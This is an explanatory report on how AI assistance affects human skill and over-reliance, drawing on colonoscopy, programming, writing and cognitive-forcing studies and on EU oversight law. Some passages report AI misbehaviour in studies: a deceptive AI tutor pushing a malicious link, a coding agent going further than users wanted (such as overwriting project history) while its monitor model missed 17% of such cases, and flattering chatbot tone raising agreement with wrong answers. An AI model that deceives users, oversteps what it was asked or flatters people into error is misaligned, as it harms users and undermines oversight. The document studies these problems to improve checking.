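The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. All 19 doctors had done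 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about 21%.

The 28.4% rate was from before AI was introduced, so the fall is evidence of lost skill, or at least of worse performance. Rogelberg (2025), in the Fortune article *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, mistakenly gives it as the rate with AI. If that were right, the fall could simply reflect the loss of AI's help, as with analyst A.

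The rate with AI was 25.3% (186 of 734 examinations), which was also lower than before the centres started using AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already become worse from using it. But some other change at the centres that winter could also have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

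The number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

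The mix of patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower detection, and the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which would tend to raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't fully adjust for why patients needed the examination, because the reason was missing for 37% of them.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. People who have had an unusually good few months tend to do worse in the next few even if their skill hasn't changed, and this may account for part of the result. A comparison group of doctors who never got the AI would have helped to show whether it did.

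The doctors may just have stopped looking as hard. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Romańczyk told Rogelberg he suspects they got used to the green box the AI draws around a growth and paid less attention when the box wasn't there, which he called the "Google Maps effect". The study collected no data on the cause.

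### Replies and later trials

In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They think doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and call this "skill reallocation". The study did not measure those parts. Three of its researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

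*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that matches the invented table more closely. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

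| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial is better evidence against a large lasting loss than against a modest one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. A doctor who had become worse only at spotting tiny growths would also have looked unchanged.

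Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. They suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. That fits the idea that doctors get into the habit of waiting for the green box.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without it. Among 4,712 matched patients, the detection rate without AI didn't decline over the three years, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. But they could have improved for other reasons over that time, and again no group of doctors worked entirely without AI.

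*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, questions whether the detection rate is the right measure. Doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. The hospital didn't assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missing adenomas were probably the less dangerous ones.

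These studies give hospitals good reason to record detection rates with and without AI separately, because a combined rate could hide a fall in the rate without AI. Together, the studies don't establish that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skill.

### Learning to program with AI

Someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Researchers then have no earlier score to compare with, so they need a group who learned without AI.

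In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library new to all of them, with or without an AI chat assistant. Trio is ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on understanding Trio's main ideas, reading code that used it, and finding errors in that code.

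Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. AI saved little time on average, although all 26 people with it finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

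Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors, over and over | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
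| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of those who had no AI. The two with the highest scores had let the assistant write their code, as had the four in the first row, so the two groups would look the same in a log that recorded only who wrote the code.

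The groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so these results don't establish that staff can use AI safely if they ask it for explanations. People who were more curious or already better at programming may have asked better questions and scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. With today's coding agents the loss could be larger, because people can finish a task without stopping to work out what to ask.

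In the study's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, even after stricter instructions. An employer who runs a withdrawal test, such as asking analysts to work without the chatbot for a day, should therefore check that they did.

### Returning to manual writing

People may also find it unpleasant to work without AI again, even if they still can. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. For the first writing task, the researchers assigned each person to write by hand, develop their own ideas with AI, or copy and paste AI answers. Everybody then wrote a second piece without AI.

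After the first task, people who had copied AI answers reported nearly 20% less ownership of the work than those who had written by hand. Their confidence that they could do the task without AI and their sense that the work was meaningful were nearly 10% lower, and both were still lower after the second task. The copiers had been more satisfied with their first piece, but once they had to write for themselves, they were 21% less satisfied than people who had written by hand both times. People who had used AI to develop their own ideas differed little from those who had worked without it.

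These results are all people's ratings of their own feelings, and none shows that the copiers wrote worse. The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, which is too short to lose a skill. Satisfaction may have fallen only because people's own drafts looked poor next to the polished ones they had just pasted. Still, an employee who dislikes writing alone will probably do less of it, and over a year could lose skill as a result.

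In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users of chatbots and similar tools in South Korea went without them for four working days and kept diaries. They put tasks off, accepted rougher writing and underestimated how long things would take. One called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another said of coding, "I don't think I can do it at all without it", and wouldn't have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week.

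That remark shows that a short, voluntary test can miss the worst dependence, because people can plan to have no difficult work during it. The researchers also chose participants who were already heavy users, six of the ten were students, and nobody measured the quality of their work. The diaries are better evidence of what dependence looks like than of how common it is.

### Outages and bans

An outage takes the tool away from people who didn't volunteer and couldn't prepare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied call-centre workers whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. The assistant raised the number of problems the workers resolved by 15% on average. During outages, workers who had used it were still faster than before they got it.

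This matches analyst C, who learned from the tool. The workers may have learned good replies by seeing them suggested, though they had also gained experience in the meantime. Their speed is weak evidence of whether they could have handled an unusual complaint alone.

A government can also take a tool away suddenly, as Italy did when it banned ChatGPT in 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used the ban to study more than 36,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Comparing Italy's change in output with the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that influenced both, such as a shared public holiday. For example, if output had fallen by 5% in Italy and 3% in the other countries, the ban would account for about two percentage points of Italy's fall.

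*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of developers' work, but that less experienced developers did better on both. If people's work improves when a tool is taken away, they were probably over-relying on it. The study itself suggests that ChatGPT made errors that beginners found hard to detect.

The study is weak evidence about lost skill. ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, and the ban also covered developers who had never used it, which would dilute any effect. Some of those who had used it could have got round the ban or switched to another tool. A similar ban today would take away much better tools from people who have used them for years, so it could have an effect even though the study found none overall in 2023.

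### Does lost skill matter if the tool stays?

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that it isn't harmful in itself for a doctor to practise a task less once a tool reliably does it, and they compare AI with calculators and autopilot. Most sailors, for example, never need to navigate by the stars, and few can, because satellite navigation is more accurate and works under cloud. They can use the time they would have spent practising with a sextant for something more useful. A graduate student in the diary study decided that she didn't need to learn to code because she was a researcher, not a developer.

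This argument is strong when the tool is reliable and nobody has to check it, but weaker when a person must still catch the tool's errors, because the skill that fades may be the one needed for checking. The purchasing clerk's $20 check saved an average of $50 on a $5,000 contract because it caught half the errors. If she forgets enough about contracts that she catches only one error in ten, the same check saves 0.02 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $10, which is less than the $20 it costs. By the cost standard she is then right to stop checking, even though the tool is no better than before and the firm now loses more to errors.

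People don't need every part of an old skill to check a tool's work, though. The clerk has to understand a penalty clause but doesn't have to be able to draft one. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly for this reason. They expect that as AI tools spread, remembering exact commands will matter less, but finding errors and understanding the design will still matter. An employer can let staff forget commands while making sure they can still find errors and understand the design.

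Outages are the other reason to keep a skill, and they matter more when the work can't wait. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice crystals disrupted its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Rogelberg writes that the crew had no effective training in flying by hand in those conditions and followed faulty automated directions. They had no time to learn. The food distributor's analyst can usually finish her board paper the next day, so missing errors is a much bigger risk for her than an outage.

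During an outage, a second tool can be a cheaper backup than a person. If one chatbot goes down, the analyst can open another, but that won't help if the same fault takes both offline. A second chatbot is also a poor check on the first if both tend to make the same mistakes.

People who are happy to let an old skill go may still want someone to keep it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the research, worries that the next generation of programmers, accountants and lawyers may never learn the basics, because AI will do the simple work that beginners used to learn from.

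### When the organisation depends on the tool

If one analyst can't write a board paper without the chatbot but her eleven colleagues can, she depends on it and the company doesn't. A company can also depend on the chatbot when no single analyst does. Suppose 12 analysts each wrote two papers a month before the chatbot and write five with it, and the board now expects 60 papers a month. If the chatbot goes down for a month, they can write only 24, and the company will miss more than half its deadlines. Testing each analyst individually wouldn't reveal this problem, because they could all be as skilled as before.

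The gap would be just as serious if the company had used the chatbot to save money by cutting its analysts from 12 to five. With the chatbot, five analysts can write 25 papers a month, about as many as 12 wrote by hand. Without it they can write 10, and the company can't quickly rehire seven people. It may also have stopped keeping the templates analysts once worked from.

Oh and colleagues argue that much of what looked like personal dependence in their participants' diaries arose because people had arranged their work around instant help and because others expected them to use AI. One participant's professor told him to use a chatbot to get paperwork over with. Someone in that position can't easily go back to working more slowly, even if they have kept their skills.

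To test whether the company depends on the tool, somebody has to switch it off for a whole process and follow the work from the first request to the finished paper. They should record who gets stuck, what information nobody can find, and whom everybody asks for help. If the whole team turns to two older analysts, the company is relying on skills it may lose when they leave. Bainbridge suspected the same of the first automated plants.

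## Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the observer found. An unplanned use may need approval, a better tool or a ban. For unchecked output, an employer can change how people see the AI's answers, how the chatbot behaves or who does the checking.

### Approving, replacing or forbidding a use

The food distributor's analysts retype spreadsheet rows into the chatbot and ask it for trends, a use the company's rule doesn't mention. Approving this use makes sense if it saves time, the company is willing to share the data with the chatbot's maker, and somebody would notice a wrong answer. The company should first test the chatbot on old spreadsheets whose trends it already knows. Testing fifty could reveal that the chatbot is bad at this but couldn't prove that it's good, because even if it gets only one wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. The approval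 should therefore say which documents it covers and what check it requires, and the company should repeat the test when the model changes.

If people have a good reason for the task but a poor way of doing it, they need a better tool. One sign of this is that several people have devised the same workaround independently. They may not switch to a new tool, since staff at Australian infrastructure companies often kept using public chatbots after an approved one became available. The people who devised the workaround should try the replacement before the company pays for it.

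A ban makes sense when a mistake could do serious harm before anyone caught it, or when the law or the maker's terms prohibit the use, as in the example of screening job applicants with Copilot. People may carry on using AI on their phones, so their work is better evidence of whether they have stopped than the company's logs. If a recruiter who screened 300 applications a day with Copilot still screens 300 after the ban, she has probably found another tool. Her employer should explain the ban and cut her daily target, or she will have a strong reason to break it.

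### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A well-known remedy for unchecked output is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this alongside two similar designs, which made people either wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

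When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time with an explanation and 48% of the time with forcing, a fairly small effect (0.36 standard deviations). On those questions, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with explanations, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. Accuracy across all questions was almost the same with forcing (57%) as with explanations (56%), which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good suggestions. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

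Whether forcing is worth the time depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 2% of them wrong, and answering first takes two extra minutes each time. If acceptance of wrong answers falls from 64% to 48%, the team spends 33 hours to avoid about three errors. With a tool that is wrong 25% of the time, as in the experiment, the same 33 hours would avoid 40 errors. An employer should use forcing only for high-stakes decisions or unreliable tools.

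It may not work even there. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study (n = 373) of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In that study, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

A newer trial tested forcing on the kind of work people now give to chatbots. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft already produced by GPT-4o. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. A control group did neither.

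The abstract says the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the results support a weaker claim. People who answered them accepted faulty drafts less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. After adjusting for the task and for differences between people, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were even less than half the control group's. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most faulty drafts. This evidence doesn't justify adding either kind of question to an employer's software, or choosing between them by asking staff which they prefer.

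Liu and colleagues argue for interrupting people only when their behaviour suggests over-reliance, for example when they paste whole paragraphs without editing. That would annoy careful users less. But nobody in their study was interrupted in this way, so the effect is unknown.

### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested people who had to find the exit from a maze with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, it reduced over-reliance.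 A written version of the same route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because following it took so much effort.

In a small follow-up, the line turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. Both results fit the cost standard, since the blue line made answers easier to check and the bonus raised the loss from a mistake. For a board paper, the closest equivalent to the blue line is a link that opens the trade survey at the right page with the figure highlighted. A three-paragraph justification of the figure from the chatbot would be closer to the written route.

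Mistakes in AI answers are rarely obvious, so designers have also tried showing how confident the AI is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a second saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no scores.

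Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step led people to search the internet less and open fewer links, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead of checking. A single score made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the AI more often. None of the designs reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately kept overconfident scores because real models often produce them, so more accurate scores might work better.

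People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Labels showing confidence or sources slightly changed how people judged an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was correct. The experiment measured people's opinions of the answers, not whether they checked them. An employer that shows confidence scores should explain them in one sentence and then see whether staff open fewer sources.

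### Answers or subtasks

Another approach is to give people part of the problem to solve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing people the AI's answers, using 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The questions covered subjects such as science, long stories and deceptive AI behaviour. Some people worked without the study's AI help. Some saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the AI split the question into subtasks, asked the person to answer the ones it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer.

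| Help people received | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing the answers helped mainly when the AI was right. When it was wrong, 61% of people still adopted its suggestion, and the gain from showing the answers, about five percentage points, could easily be due to chance. Overall, people who saw the answers got 38.3% right, hardly better than the AI alone (37.7%).

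Subtasks avoided that lopsided pattern, but they didn't help anyone much. Overall, about 26% of answers were correct with subtasks, compared with 28% without help. Subtasks worked better on questions that needed several separate facts, where each person could look up one fact at a time. They worked worst on deception, where every majority answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

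Xu and colleagues suggest that subtasks caused less over-reliance because people didn't see the model's answers. But they also describe a screen that showed the AI's proposed answer to each subtask, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Their participants were also lay people, some of whom worked on graduate-level chemistry. A company could still use subtasks for work that divides into separate parts, such as finding five figures for a board paper. A person should write the list of subtasks and include the most important question, which for the board paper is whether to build the warehouses at all.

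Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these than the models in these trials did, which reduces the benefit of any remedy that slows down every answer. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

### The chatbot's manner

A friendly style may make people accept more wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which answered three of them wrongly. Half the participants, chosen at random, got warm answers that began "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The others got the same answers in a neutral style. Everybody could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

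Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (a log-odds of 0.72, *p* = 0.030). Someone who would otherwise agree with 40% of wrong answers would agree with about 58%. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked, or on how many questions they got right. More agreement with wrong answers need not mean fewer correct ones, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The evidence that warmth increased agreement is fairly weak, since this was one of several tests and only just reached significance. "Amazing question!" is also flattery, so the study can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of praise.

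People's own habits made a much bigger difference to checking. In all, 82 people visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit those websites. Pyae's survey, by contrast, found no relationship between trust and checking, but Pyae asked people whether they checked, while Yazan and colleagues recorded whether they did. They measured trust only after the task, though, so the experience of checking may have affected it. An employer that finds a similar split should concentrate on the people who never check instead of sending everyone the same reminder.

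Yazan and colleagues also suggest checking one AI tool against another, because people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate. But those people weren't more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI sources. They may just have been better at using AI, so the result is weak support for making a second chatbot the standard check.

A chatbot's confident tone can also affect how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Employers can often set the chatbot's tone through its instructions, and can ask for plain answers without praise at no cost. User ratings are a poor way to judge the change, because people tend to give high ratings even to conversations that could mislead them.

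Employers can also change how they describe the tool. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers relied on an AI less after hearing that it might have values of its own. Changing the description doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it improves the writing only if the AI text people would have accepted is worse than what they write themselves.

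Chatbot makers have their own policies on this. In October 2026, OpenAI made human agency one of five values in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, models are meant to serve what people value and ordinarily to treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. When the food distributor's analyst clearly asks for a finished market figure, a model following this guidance might reasonably give it to her without asking her to estimate it first. An employer that wants the chatbot to ask should write that into the chatbot's instructions and test whether it does.

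### Fewer checks or automatic ones

People who have to check everything soon stop looking closely. An employer can ask them to check less often, or give the routine checks to software.

To check less often, an employer has to choose which output people will review, and the AI's own confidence is a poor guide. Xu and colleagues took a set of 952 questions and tried sending people only the ones where the AI was unsure. The AI alone got 68.9% right and the best combination of AI and people got 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to confirm. People had been right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing would have reached 77.8%. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It makes more sense to choose by how serious a mistake would be, and to add a random sample of everything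 else.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the other option. Users were approving almost every action the coding agent proposed, so the company gave many of those approvals to a second AI model. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, run without review. For riskier actions, the second model quickly decides whether to allow or block them, then reconsiders any it would block. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's reasons, so those reasons can't sway its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks a person.

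The system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It could also be higher, because the 52 include only cases that somebody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

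In Anthropic's separate test, paid testers approved about 86% of planted dangerous commands. If 30 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, reviewers like them would let about 26 through, while the software would let about five through and block about four harmless actions. The two tests used different actions, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

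The main objection to automatic checks is that people lose the practice they need for hard cases, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. How much this matters depends on what the routine checks taught them. Somebody who clicks "approve" hundreds of times without reading learns very little about dangerous commands, so they lose little by stopping. But a new purchasing clerk who compares chatbot summaries with simple contracts is learning how contracts work. If software checks the simple ones, she will meet her first difficult contract without that experience.

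The clerk's firm could give her ten old contracts a month, with some known errors in their summaries, and review her answers with her. At $20 a check, this would cost $200 a month. It would also show whether she can still find errors, which the routine checks never did.

### Oversight duties in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias.

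Article 26 sets duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems, including employers, but these duties don't cover a chatbot that drafts board papers. Deployers must follow the system's instructions for use, monitor how it works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also tell the affected workers and their representatives. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

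Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer must catch. Warnings, such as a slide about automation bias, are weak protection. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect, and Villavicencio and colleagues began their medical trial from the fact that people accept wrong answers despite the warnings on every major chatbot. A recruiter who has ten seconds for each application and needs her manager's permission to overrule the ranking has little authority or support. An employer preparing for 2027 could test its overseers on old applications with known errors, and record how many errors they find and how long they take.

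### A three-month plan

Suppose the food distributor has watched its 12 analysts for two weeks and checked 300 market figures from last quarter's board papers. It finds that 36 (12%) are wrong, and most of those came from the chatbot. The analysts opened a source for only about a third of their figures. When the observer asks why, they explain that the whole team shares two logins to the company's trade database, and both are usually in use.

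Banning market questions would probably lead the analysts to ask them on their phones, and making everyone estimate each figure first would slow down every paper for an uncertain benefit. The company instead buys ten more logins and requires each figure in a paper to link to the page it came from. The links make checking easier, as the highlighted route did in the large mazes. To find out whether the change works, the company picks six analysts by lot to start straight away, and the other six start after three months.

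| What the company measures | How | Result that would justify keeping the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures in finished papers | Somebody outside the team checks 300 figures from each group, with the links removed | No more than half the rate in the group still waiting |
| Extra time | Analysts note how long each paper takes | No more than 30 minutes a paper |
| Good answers rejected | Both groups judge the same 40 old chatbot answers, half of them right | No more than five percentage points above the waiting group |

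The company writes down these limits before it starts. At five minutes a figure, checking all 600 takes 50 hours. If the waiting group gets 12% of its figures wrong and the other group gets 4% wrong, the difference is eight percentage points, with a margin of error of at least four points. The real margin is wider because one careless analyst could account for many of the errors. The test of old answers is too small to detect a modest rise in under-reliance, but would show if analysts had started rejecting nearly everything.

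The person checking the figures should also open a sample of the links afterwards. If many lead to pages that don't contain the figure, the analysts are pasting in links to satisfy the rule. If the pages do contain the figures but as many figures are wrong as before, the database may be out of date. If both groups improve equally, the company can't attribute the improvement to the logins, because a new model, or knowing that somebody was checking, could have caused it.
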